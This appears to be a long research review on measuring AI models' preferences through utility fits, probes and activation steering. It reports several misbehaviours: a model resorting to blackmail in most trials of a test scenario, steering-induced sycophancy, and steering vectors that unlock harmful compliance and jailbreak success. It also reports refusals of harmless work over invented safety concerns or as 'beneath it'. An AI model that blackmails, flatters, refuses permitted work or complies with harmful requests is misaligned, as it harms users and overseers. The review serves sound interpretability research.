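*Utility Engineering* tested this for 23 models, using 500 short descriptions of states of the world, which make 124,750 possible pairs. By default, Mazeika and colleagues sampled about 9,000 pairs, choosing informative ones as they went, and asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order.

In 92.0% of held-out pairs, the fitted scores correctly predicted which option GPT-4o chose more often. When Mazeika and colleagues fitted scores to random answers, the figure was 50.3%. Accuracy was higher for models that did better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Larger models had fewer circular preferences, and the largest had them in under 1% of sampled triples. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems "emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense".

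The comparison with random answers rules out noise but few other explanations. A model that ranked the 500 outcomes by how pleasant their descriptions sounded would also be consistent, and a utility model would predict its answers just as well. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, and checked whether the model named the option with the highest score. Larger models did so more often, but Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smaller models, did so only 36.6% of the time.

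They then tried to change this model's preferences. They used a language model to simulate a citizens' assembly, with member profiles drawn from US census data, and collected the assembly's answers to forced-choice questions. After they trained Llama-3.1-8B to give each answer as often as the assembly did, its agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

This shows that developers can change a model's stated preferences, including on questions outside the training set, but not that the original scores were right. The training target was the assembly's answers, not the scores, so the procedure would have worked equally well if the scores had been wrong. Buchanan and Foster similarly trained a Llama model to two levels of risk aversion they had chosen. To test the original attribution, a researcher would have to use the old scores to predict how some other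 behavior would change. The nearest result to such a test is that the model chose its highest-scoring option in 30.0% of open-ended questions after retraining, compared with 36.6% before. Both sets of scores thus predicted open-ended answers poorly, the new ones slightly worse than the old.

### Sensitivity to wording and context

A single score per option can't fully describe a model whose choices depend on how someone asks. Buchanan and Foster measured this dependence in 12 models by having them choose between investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation. When the two portfolios were identical, an unbiased model would have picked each label half the time. On an index where 1 means an even split and 0 means the same label every time, nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1.

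They also added a third portfolio that was worse than the other two in both return and risk, which should not affect the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. They scored the models on another index, where 1 means these odds did not change and 0.5 means they changed threefold. Scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.92, and half the models scored about 0.5 or lower.

But after correction for position, every model favored a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and most had almost no circular preferences. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences isn't, so the instability mainly affects choices between close options. A utility model could then predict held-out pairs accurately, since accuracy depends only on which option wins, and still give unreliable percentages.

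Context can have a larger effect than this. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) gave models a choice that included a premium product. Describing the purchase as a special treat instead of a normal purchase raised the rate of premium choices by 248%. Paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised it by 36%. The premium product therefore needs a different score in each context. These results don't show that models lack preferences, because people respond to similar cues.

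In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) object to forced choice, which they say mixes genuine preferences with other influences. A model that is indifferent, or would rather not answer, still has to pick "A" or "B". *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences.

The main reply is that different methods give similar rankings. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, used models' pairwise choices to rank possible recipients of donations, then had the same models rank 36 of them in a single answer. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 or 0.92 in all five models, where 1 means identical order. Wang and colleagues also found that revealed preferences became more coherent as capability increased. The gap between a model's favorite and least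 favorite kinds of question was typically large enough to imply that it would choose the favorite 97% of the time.

### Do the scores predict what models do?

Predicting more answers to the same kind of question is a weak test. Slama and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute went further by comparing each model's ranking of 72 recipients with its behavior in separate conversations, without ever telling the models to act on their preferences.

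| Behavior | Relation to the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to support | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing a $100,000 donation among 36 recipients | Correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less-preferred recipients, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answering reading questions to win money for a recipient | Two models slightly more accurate for preferred recipients, one slightly less, two unaffected |
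| Multi-step research and hacking tasks done to benefit a recipient | No effect detected |

The relation weakens as the behavior becomes less like the original question. Advising someone to support one recipient over another is almost the same task as stating which one is better. On reading questions, a less similar task, the gap between the most and least preferred recipients was under one percentage point. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may outweigh their preferences when they work for a user. They also caution that the multi-step experiments were too small to detect modest effects.

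A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utility models to seven language models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. They then asked the models to write competition entries, including essays and grant abstracts. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or bottom third of that model's own ranking. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome compared the two entries.

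The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), so the preference had no detectable effect. The models were able to write better entries, since those written with an added appeal to work hard won 76.8% of the time. What the sponsor would fund also affected the results, as entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached.

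In a LessWrong discussion of this result, *do llms have desires*, a commenter pointed out that it is hard to make an essay task realistic while telling the model that lives depend on it. The reply was that any hint about what the experimenters want would itself change the model's behavior. Other tasks might therefore give a different answer. But the experiment is already an intervention on the situation, and its forecast relied on the assumption that a model works harder for outcomes it ranks higher, which isn't contained in the scores and turned out to be false. The ranking can still be an accurate account of what the models choose, but it is poor evidence that they want those outcomes in the sense of making an effort to get them, as a person would.

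### Models of trade-offs

A utility model gives each option a score but doesn't explain it. Economists and cognitive scientists instead use a formula that calculates the score from a few quantities, such as money and risk, and estimate the weight of each quantity in the AI model's choices. Such a formula can also predict choices between new options, so its predictions can be wrong in more ways.

Buchanan and Foster's formula for the value of a portfolio is

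V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. Take a portfolio with a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, and a safer one with 5% and 10%. A model with β = 0.003 values them at 7.0 and about 4.6, so it takes the risk. With β = 0.011 the values are −1.0 and about 3.6, and it plays safe. The 12 models' estimates ran from 0.0031 to 0.0114, so a customer who asks two models for the same advice could get opposite answers.

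Estimates of fairness have been less consistent. *LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted a standard formula to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. The models showed more "guilt" (a dislike of getting more than the other player) and less "envy" (a dislike of getting less) than people did. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) used the same formula and found that the models disliked inequality more than people do, but hiding the social context moved the models toward maximizing their own payoff.

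Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared preferences measured by questionnaire-style choices with preferences inferred from games. Apart from a constant scale factor, their formula is

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + nE.

X is the model's own earnings, Y is its partner's earnings and E is an effect on the environment. The weights m, q and n set how much earnings, equality and the environment matter, and a is the share of concern for earnings that goes to the partner. In one game, each player receives 10 tokens a round and can put some into a common fund. A contribution increases the players' total earnings but costs the contributor money.

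A model that contributes little may not care about its partner, or it may not have thought ahead. Armstrong and Mindermann described this problem of separating an agent's goals from its skill at pursuing them. Abels and colleagues handle it by estimating both together. They include parameters for short-sighted planning, random errors and a tendency to repeat the last move, and they initially assume that far-sighted, consistent play is more likely. The data can outweigh this assumption, but when two explanations fit equally well, the assumption determines which one is favored.

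Abels and colleagues tested three models. In 15 choice tests, mostly established ones, all three models weighed their partner's earnings about equally with their own. In the games, they gave the partner's earnings almost no weight. The researchers then used the preferences from the tests to predict the last round of each game, when planning ahead makes no difference. In every game, every model took more for itself than its test answers implied. Parameters estimated in one game did help to predict choices in the others, so the games seem to share something that the tests don't measure. The models showed little concern about inequality in either the tests or the games, unlike those in the earlier studies. The studies used different models and methods, but their disagreement makes it hard to generalize about how much language models dislike inequality.

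*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied the trade-off between honesty and kindness. In one scenario, someone bakes a cake that the speaker privately rates from one to five stars, and the model picks one of eight things for the speaker to say, such as "not amazing". The value of a remark is calculated with a formula originally developed for people. It is a weighted sum of how much the remark tells the listener, how good the remark makes the listener feel, and how well it conveys the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project.

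On held-out data, the fitted weights had an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for weights picked at random. Beating random weights is a low bar, since a simpler formula might do as well. Stronger evidence for the weights is that they changed as expected when Murthy and colleagues told the models to be informative or to make the listener feel good. The models shifted more than people do when given the same goals.

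### What numeric self-reports measure

A simpler method would be to ask a model for a number describing how it feels or what it wants. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested whether such numbers match what is happening inside the network. They studied happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity, which are closer to moods than to goals, but researchers ask about goals in the same way.

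They generated 100 conversations with each of eight models. After every reply, they asked the model to rate its state from 0 to 9, without letting the question affect the rest of the conversation. They also trained a linear probe for each state and read it twice, once over the reply before the question and once at the start of the model's answer to it.

The ratings were only weakly related to the first probe reading. Even where the relationship was significant, the first reading explained an average of 2.0% of the variation in ratings, compared with 13.6% for the second. Asking the question moved the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the previous reply moved it just as much. Over a conversation, ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose on average while the corresponding probe scores fell.

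Steering along the probes' directions changed the models' behavior in the expected way, which suggests the probes were not at fault. It also shifted the ratings as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so the models seem to use these directions when they answer. But a rating was more closely related to its own probe than to the probes for the other three states in only nine of the 32 combinations. A rating of happiness may therefore depend on the model's internal state and still be a bad measure of how happy the model was before anyone asked. The results did not improve with scale up to 27 billion parameters, the size of the largest model.

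### What a good fit is worth

A well-fitted utility model is useful for forecasting in conditions like those of the original test. For example, a charity that wants to know whether a chatbot will recommend it can learn a lot from the chatbot's pairwise choices without knowing why it makes them. Forecasts for new kinds of task need separate evidence, as the writing competitions and games show.

A good fit also sets a baseline for anyone who claims, as Gilg and colleagues do, to have found a preference inside the network. The claim should predict something that the fitted scores alone do not, such as the effect of changing that preference.

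The fitted scores can make that prediction precise. In the example with three tasks, suppose a researcher claims that an edit lowers the appeal of the poem by 1 and changes nothing else. The model should then choose the poem over the list 60% of the time instead of 80%, and over the form 77% of the time instead of 90%. It should still choose the list over the form 70% of the time. An edit that only made the model's answers more random would also lower the first two figures, but it would move the third toward 50%.

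## Steering experiments on preferences and values

Steering lets a researcher change a supposed preference without changing the prompt. One of the first steering experiments used a small network that moves a mouse through mazes toward a piece of cheese. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found 11 channels in the network that tracked where the cheese was. Each channel is a grid of activations laid out like a map of the maze. They could often send the mouse to a different place by changing the activations at the matching point on the map. Their control was partial, and the mouse also tended to head for the top-right corner, which the cheese had always been near during training.

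Researchers do not know in advance where a language model represents a preference, such as a liking for poems, so they first have to find a direction in the activations that might represent it. They then have to show that this direction reflects how much the model favors a task and not just what the task is about.

### Finding a preference vector

Gilg and colleagues looked for such a direction in two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They trained a linear probe on 4,000 of the 6,000 tasks to predict the fitted utilities, tuned it on another 1,000 and tested it on the remaining 1,000. For Gemma, they read the activations at the token that ends the user's message. The message contained a single task, so the model had no other task to compare it with.

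On the test tasks, the probe's scores correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. To check that the probe hadn't just learned which topics each model prefers, Gilg and colleagues left out one of 14 topics at a time, trained on the other 13 and tested on the missing one. The correlations fell only to 0.83 and 0.87. They also trained a probe on a text encoder, a separate model that summarizes a text as a vector. This probe predicted the utilities less well, and the gap was wider for topics left out of training.

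Keeping the task fixed and changing the preference gives better evidence. When the prompt said "you adore cheese" or the opposite, the probe's scores for tasks about cheese moved closely with the model's choices (correlation 0.95). A harder test used a ten-sentence biography in which only one sentence changed, from fascination with a subject to boredom with it. Out of 50 tasks, the probe's score changed most for the one about that subject in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

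One test used a prompt that told the model to play an evil character. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic, and supplied a reply that carried out each request. They recorded the probe's score at the end of each reply. The table gives the average probe score in Gemma for the harmful requests minus the average for the harmless ones.

| Probe | Ordinary assistant | Evil character |
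|---|---|---|
| Trained on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Trained on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The probe on Gemma's activations rated the harmful tasks higher when the model played a character who likes them. The text encoder's probe did not reverse on the same conversations. This suggests that the direction in Gemma follows the current character's preferences rather than a fixed property such as harmfulness. But the reversal was clean only in Gemma and only at the end of the reply. At the end of the user's message, and at both positions in Qwen, the difference shrank toward zero without changing sign. The text encoder's ratings of true and false statements did reverse when the prompt told the model to lie, so it is not a purely descriptive baseline.

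The probe also had some success with other characters. The evil character's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the ordinary assistant's, but at +0.24 with the predictions of the probe trained on the assistant. The second correlation is weak, but a probe that simply repeated the assistant's preferences would have produced a negative one. The result may depend on role-play. When Gilg and colleagues instead trained Qwen's weights to make it sadistic, a probe from the original model predicted almost nothing about the new model's preferences (correlation −0.10).

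### Steering the choice between two tasks

Gilg and colleagues showed Gemma two tasks, added the preference vector to the activations at one task's tokens, and subtracted it at the other's. When they did this at layer 23, with the vector scaled to 0.06 times the average length of that layer's activation vector, the model chose the task where they had added the vector about 99% of the time. When they reversed the signs, it chose the same task about 1% of the time. A random direction of the same size had no effect. They tested 150 pairs of tasks, each in both orders, and the result held even when one task was harmful and the other wasn't.

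Steering only one of the tasks had a smaller effect. When both tasks were harmless, steering against one could stop the model from choosing it at all, but steering toward one made the model only slightly more likely to choose it. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model already values most ordinary tasks so highly that steering can't raise their value much further.

A new experiment might produce a somewhat smaller swing than 1% to 99%. Gilg and colleagues chose layer 23 in a trial with 50 pairs, and 38 of the 150 later pairs contained a task from that trial. After seeing the results, they also chose 0.06 as the largest strength to display, informed by a check that the model still wrote coherently. A new experiment would still very likely produce some swing, because the random direction had no effect at the same layer and strength.

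What the vector represents is harder to establish. It may strengthen the model's obedience to whatever character the prompt describes. Gilg and colleagues argue against this because the evil character chose helpful tasks when they steered towards those tasks. They concede that they have not ruled out other explanations involving instruction following or how much a task stands out. The vector might just mark a task as "pick this one". An experimenter could check by asking the model which of the two tasks it would rather *drop*. The model should name the steered task less often if the vector raises the task's appeal, and more often if the vector is only a mark.

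Steering whole conversations gave mixed evidence. At a strength of 0.05, Gemma's compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 65%, as expected if the vector made those tasks more appealing. At −0.05, it refused some harmless requests, citing invented safety concerns. But with positive steering it also refused some work as beneath it, which would not be expected if the vector only made tasks more appealing. The vector seems to represent more than the appeal of the current task, perhaps including how self-assured the model's replies are.

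### What a weak edit shows

An earlier report from the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, described a much weaker effect. Its probe, from layer 31 of Gemma, predicted utilities about as well as the later one (correlation 0.86). Steering with it changed the probability of choosing a task by about 17%, and only on 300 pairs where the model had been undecided. Steering with a random direction again had no effect. The report called the evidence for a causal role weak and raised the question of why the effect was so modest.

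The choice of layer seems to explain much of this. In the later sweep, steering worked best between layers 17 and 26, while the probe predicted best at layer 32. Anyone relying on the 17% result alone would have concluded that the direction hardly mattered and underestimated the effect of steering a few layers earlier.

Trying more layers and strengths when steering a model makes a failure stronger evidence against a claimed preference, but a success weaker evidence for it. As an invented example, suppose a first attempt at steering works 40% of the time if the claim is true and 2% of the time if it is false. A success then multiplies the odds in favor of the claim by 20, while a failure multiplies them by 0.6/0.98, or about 0.6. Now suppose the researcher tries many layers and strengths, so that at least one works 90% of the time if the claim is true and 10% if it is false. A success now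 multiplies the odds by 9 and a failure by about 0.11. Because the search also raises the chance of success when the claim is false, a matched control should go through the same search as the vector it is compared with.

By this standard, the failure to steer Qwen deserves some weight. Gilg and colleagues tried six layers, and at the best one the difference between positive and negative steering was 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Strengths up to 40 times larger didn't help. However, they used only ten pairs of tasks, and this kind of steering tends to work less well on models that, like Qwen, send each token through a selection of specialized subnetworks. The preference vector is therefore a finding about Gemma that may or may not hold for other models.

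Gilg and colleagues also deleted the component along the preference vector from every token's activations in Gemma. The model's usual choice stayed the same in 98% to 99% of pairs, even when they did this at layer 23. Deleting random directions changed more choices, leaving 75% to 97% the same. So adding the vector can redirect the model's choices, but the model can make its usual choices without it. Gilg and colleagues think the choice probably depends on many directions at once, and they claim only that this direction predicts and steers choices. The result is evidence against the stronger claim that the vector is the model's preference, because removing it should then have had a large effect.

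They also looked for where the model stores its choice. They ran the same pair of tasks in the opposite order and copied the activations at the end of the message into the original run. This flipped the choice in 57% of cases. In a smaller set where copying usually worked, it still worked 31% of the time after they replaced both tasks with unrelated ones. The model therefore stores its choice at that point partly as a position, such as "the second task", regardless of what that task is.

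### Emotion concepts and preferences

Gilg and colleagues derived their vector from choices, which gave it an advantage in predicting them. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic derived vectors from stories about emotions instead. They had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. To get a vector for an emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories for that emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions. They also removed directions that varied a lot in emotionally neutral text. They stress that such vectors do not imply that the model feels anything.

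To measure preferences, the researchers had the model choose between every pair of 64 activities, presenting each pair in both orders. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. They then separately asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured how strongly the description activated each emotion vector. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo ratings at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

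In the steering test, the researchers added an emotion vector to the descriptions of half the activities and left the other half unchanged. "Blissful" raised the steered activities' ratings by an average of 212 points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the Elo scale used in chess, an activity that had been evenly matched with another would win about 77% of the time with "blissful" steering and 15% with "hostile" steering.

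They repeated this steering experiment with 35 emotion vectors. The more strongly an emotion had correlated with preference before steering, the more steering with its vector changed the ratings (r = 0.85). This is stronger support than a single successful edit, because the unsteered data predicted both the direction of the effect and which vectors would have the largest effects.

The edits were large, though. They covered several layers, and their strength was half the average length of the activation vector, about eight times the strongest setting that Gilg and colleagues showed. They might also fail Woodward's requirement that an intervention act only through the supposed cause, since "hostile" could lower a rating by making the model misread "help someone learn" as something unpleasant. The ratings come from the model's answers "A" or "B", and the model did not have to carry out the activity.

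### Replications in open models

Other researchers soon found largely the same arrangement of emotion vectors in models with public weights. In Claude, the main axis along which the vectors differ has a correlation of 0.81 with valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues found correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 in two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. *Gemotions*, a replication on Gemma4-31B, found a similar axis at all 11 layers it examined.

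The way a model's emotion vectors are arranged is weak evidence about its preferences. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports emotional structure even in a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. The second axis of that structure matched arousal, or how intense an emotion is, at 0.64. Any system that predicts human writing well probably has to keep track of how people feel, so finding these vectors doesn't show whether an assistant's choices depend on them.

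*Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026), the only one of these replications to report a preference-steering test, repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the correlations replicated, including one of −0.71 for "hostile", but steering mostly had the opposite of the expected effect. Only 3 of the 35 vectors shifted the ratings in the expected direction, and across all 35 the correlation between the vectors' correlations and their steering effects was −0.96. The shifts were also tiny, with "content" lowering ratings by 4.6 points and "hostile" raising them by 0.7.

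Hong argues that the average fell because positive emotions lowered the ratings of harmful activities more than they raised those of helpful ones. As support, Hong cites an earlier run without the unsafe and misaligned activities, which produced effects with the expected signs. Hong also attributes the small effects to Llama's weaker preferences, since its ratings covered a range 3.6 times narrower than Claude's. The narrower range accounts for only part of the difference, because the effect of the positive emotion was about 46 times smaller. Another possible reason is that Hong steered at a single layer.

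Hong says the correlation of −0.96 confirms a strong causal structure. The correlation does suggest that the vectors have a systematic effect. But the claim that "blissful" makes activities more attractive to the model predicts a direction as well as a pattern, and the direction was wrong in Llama. Hong also reports no comparison with random vectors, which matters because the average shift is less than 1% of the range.

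Steering has worked somewhat better on other behavior. According to *The Geometry of Yes*, steering toward positive emotions made both Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B more sycophantic (readier to flatter or agree with the user), as it did in Claude. *Gemotions* tested a model in a scenario where it could resort to blackmail. The model did so in 86% of trials without steering, 82% with added calm, 89% with added desperation and 91% with calm subtracted. The rates fall in the expected order, but with 100 trials per condition, even the gap between 82% and 91% could be due to chance. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered a model between joy and anger, and three raters who didn't know which text was which agreed that the tone changed as intended. The text stayed fluent when the model was steered toward joy but became garbled profanity when it was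 steered toward anger.

### Values with and without a prompt

Values such as security or tradition are broader than preferences between tasks. To find a vector for a value, a researcher can compare replies in which the model happens to express it with replies in which it doesn't, or instruct the model to hold the value and make the same comparison. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, did both for ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, using 26,334 real user queries. They call the first kind of vector intrinsic and the second prompted.

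The two vectors for a value overlap, and Han and colleagues wanted to know whether each would still work without the overlap. To remove it from the intrinsic vector, they computed

v_int − [(v_int·v_prompt) / (v_prompt·v_prompt)] v_prompt,

and they did the reverse for the prompted vector. For example, if the intrinsic vector were (5, 0) and the prompted one (3, 4), then removing the overlap from the prompted vector would leave (0, 4).

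The researchers steered Qwen2.5-7B with each version and had it answer the Portrait Values Questionnaire, both by choosing from a scale and in its own words. The table shows how much the steered value's score rose on average across ten values and five languages.

| Vector | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free-form answers (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
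| Intrinsic, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

Without the overlap, the prompted vector kept 73% of its effect on the questionnaire but only half of its effect on free-form answers, so some of what it adds may be specific to questionnaires. Han and colleagues found that the remaining part of the vector strongly promotes stock words for a value, such as "achieve" and "excellence" for achievement, and such associations may raise questionnaire scores.

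The difference between the prompted and intrinsic vectors pointed in a similar direction for all ten values. Steering along the average of these differences made models far more willing to obey prompts that told them to answer harmful requests. On one set of such requests, the prompts' success rate in Llama-3.1-8B rose from 13.3% to 97.2%. A vector made by telling a model to value tradition therefore contains a good deal of general obedience, which makes it weaker evidence of what the model values on its own.

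The evidence that the vectors also capture values comes from tests unlike the questionnaire. In a benchmark built from text-based games, steering toward power increased power-seeking and ethical violations, while steering toward benevolence reduced both. The vectors were extracted from English replies but also worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. Steering lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, so Han and colleagues chose the highest strength that lowered it by less than five points.

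Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, tested another kind of transfer. They trained probes on abstract passages about ten values, such as equality and courage, in six models with up to 9 billion parameters. They then used the probes' directions to steer three kinds of judgment. Steering toward equality made a model more likely to say that a described event involved equality, and more likely to choose the egalitarian option in a decision. It didn't change the model's judgment of whether an abstract passage was about equality.

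Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may be "stable anchors" that resist steering. Their choice of test cases could explain the result more simply, as they partly acknowledge. For events and decisions, they excluded cases where the model's initial answer was too one-sided, but nearly all the abstract passages were one-sided because they were plainly about the value or plainly not. An edit that moves a 50% probability to 70% might move a 99% probability by less than one point, so the same edit could appear to have much less effect on the abstract passages.

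### Money now or money later

The studies of patience come closest to measuring a preference in units that people use. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, gave Qwen3-32B questions, each with a short-term and a long-term answer, such as what a team can deliver in 30 days or where it wants to be in ten years. They averaged the activations over each kind of answer and used the difference between the two averages as a steering vector.

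On 100 new questions of this type, the model chose the long-term answer 77% of the time without steering. With the strongest settings at layer 44, this fell to 34% under negative steering and rose to 93% under positive steering. Random vectors of the same length changed the figure by at most 5.6 percentage points.

Mráz and Shenk then tested the vector on a task they had not used to derive it, in which a user asks whether to take a sum of money now or a larger one later. They varied the sums and the delays, from an hour to ten years, to find how much larger the later sum had to be before the model was indifferent. Without steering, the model treated $100 now as equal to $267 later, on average. Strong short-term steering at layer 40 raised the later sum to $834, and strong long-term steering lowered it to $112. Random vectors produced smaller shifts in no consistent direction.

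This is good evidence that the vector affects more than the wording of answers about 30-day plans, but it is less clear that the vector affects only patience. Mráz and Shenk note that long-term answers in their data also tend to be more abstract and less urgent, and they didn't compare steering with telling the model to think long-term. They also tested the vector on travel planning, where the model has to fit transport, meals and hotels into a consistent itinerary. Moderate long-term steering improved the plans' performance on common-sense checks, while short-term steering and very strong long-term steering worsened it. A change in patience alone would not obviously improve a travel plan. The strongest settings were also very large, at 36% to 63% of the length of the activation vector in the experiments with the original kind of question.

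Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, studied the much smaller Qwen3-4B. Shenk is an author of both papers, so they aren't fully independent. Steering at layer 22 made the odds of a long-term answer 3.4 times higher, but slightly stronger steering damaged the writing. The effect was weak at layer 26, where their probe was most accurate.

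The researchers also asked the unsteered model to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, and told it that the money would count only if it arrived within one to five years. The model chose the ten-year option about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order in which the options appeared. So steering can make this model's answers more or less long-term even though the model doesn't reliably connect a payment's date with whether the payment is useful. Calling the steered quantity "patience" implies a good deal of understanding that the model lacks.

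### Forecasting the size of the shift

Most of these studies predict the direction of a change but not its size, which is hard to test when steering is strong. In a logit utility model, moving an evenly balanced choice to 99% takes a shift of 4.6 in the difference between the two options' scores. A shift of 10 would also look like near-certainty, so we can't tell from a result of 99% whether the edit had the effect the fitted scores imply.

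A researcher could instead use weaker steering, adjusted to produce a moderate shift in one pair of options, as in the example of the poem, the list and the tax form, and then compare the model's other choices with the utility model's forecasts. This would also check for unintended changes in other preferences, which tests of fluency and general knowledge can miss.

Researchers should predict steering's effect on effort separately from its effect on choice. Zhou and Ackerman found that models wrote no better when a win would bring about an outcome they ranked highly, so raising a task's appeal might change which task a model picks without changing how hard it works. To test this, an experimenter could steer the model toward a task, assign that task whatever the model prefers, and have judges compare the result with unsteered work. The steering would have to be weak enough not to spoil the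 writing, and steering with a random vector of the same length would show how much of any difference came simply from disturbing the model.

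## Why the direction that predicts best may not steer best

Gilg and colleagues steered with the weights of a linear probe, while Mráz and Shenk steered with the difference between two average activations. Even from the same data, the two methods can produce vectors that point in quite different directions. So when steering with an accurate probe's weights fails to change a model's choices, the model may not use the information the probe found, or the weights may just be a poor way of changing that information.

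### A probe and a mean difference from the same data

Suppose a network has only two activations, and a researcher records them for tasks the model favors and tasks it doesn't. The favored tasks average 2 higher on the first activation and 0.5 higher on the second, so the mean difference Δμ is (2, 0.5). Within each group, the two activations vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25, so the within-class covariance matrix C is diag(4, 0.25).

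A probe with weights w gives each task the score w·h. It separates the groups well if their average scores are far apart compared with the spread of scores inside each group. The best w maximizes

(w·Δμ)² / (wᵀCw),

where the top is the squared gap between the average scores and the bottom is the variance within a group. Setting the derivative to zero shows that Cw must be proportional to Δμ, so the best direction is

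w = C⁻¹Δμ.

This is Fisher's linear discriminant. Here C⁻¹ is diag(0.25, 4), so w is (0.5, 2). The discriminant puts most of its weight on the second activation, where the gap is smaller but the readings are less noisy. If the activations are normally distributed, it scores a random favored task above a random other task 84% of the time, compared with 77% for the mean difference used as a probe.

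The cosine between the two directions is

(0.5 × 2 + 2 × 0.5) / (√4.25 × √4.25) = 2 / 4.25 ≈ 0.47,

which is an angle of about 62 degrees. A push of length 1 along the discriminant moves the activations only 0.47 of the way that an equal push along the mean difference would, and it also moves them 0.88 sideways.

Whether this makes the discriminant worse for steering depends on the rest of the network. A small push v changes behavior by roughly g·v, where g is the behavior's sensitivity to each activation. Neither method measures g. The mean difference would steer four times as strongly as the discriminant if later layers used only the first activation, but only a quarter as strongly if they used only the second.

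One reason the mean difference may steer better than a probe is that a good probe may rely on activations that have nothing to do with the concept. Suppose one activation equals the model's liking for a task plus the task's length, and another equals the length alone. The best probe for liking cancels out length by subtracting the second activation from the first, which gives it weights (1, −1). Steering with those weights would raise the first activation and lower the second, as if the task had become shorter. If favored tasks have the same average length as others, the mean difference is (1, 0), so steering with it wouldn't change the second activation.

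### Steering at a fixed side effect

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the gap in three models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They mainly studied truthfulness, using true and false answers to questions, and sentiment, using positive and negative Yelp reviews. Neither is a goal, so their results apply to goals only by analogy.

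Instead of comparing just two directions, they built a family that runs from one to the other:

w_λ ∝ (C + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix and each direction has length 1. In the two-activation example, λ = 0 gives the discriminant, λ = 1 gives a direction along (1, 1), and very large values give the mean difference. Real models have thousands of activations per token, more than the number of examples, so C has no inverse and some positive λ is unavoidable. Sadeghi and Becker measure λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per activation.

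A direction could look better at steering only because it disturbs the model more. To prevent this, they compared all directions at the same side effect on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. They measured the side effect by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as two probability distributions move apart. If the model gives next token t the probability p(t) without steering and q(t) with it, the divergence is

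KL = Σ p(t) ln( p(t) / q(t) ),

summed over all tokens. It is zero if steering changes nothing. If the model was evenly split between two tokens and steering makes the split 53 to 47, the divergence is about 0.002. The budgets in the main experiments were about this size, between 0.0013 and 0.0028.

For both concepts in all three models, the best probes had λ near τ, while the best steering directions had λ between 10τ and 316τ, which put them closer to the mean difference. The best probes ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were at least as close to the mean difference as the best probes were. These combinations share three models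 and two datasets, so they are much weaker evidence than 60 independent tests would be.

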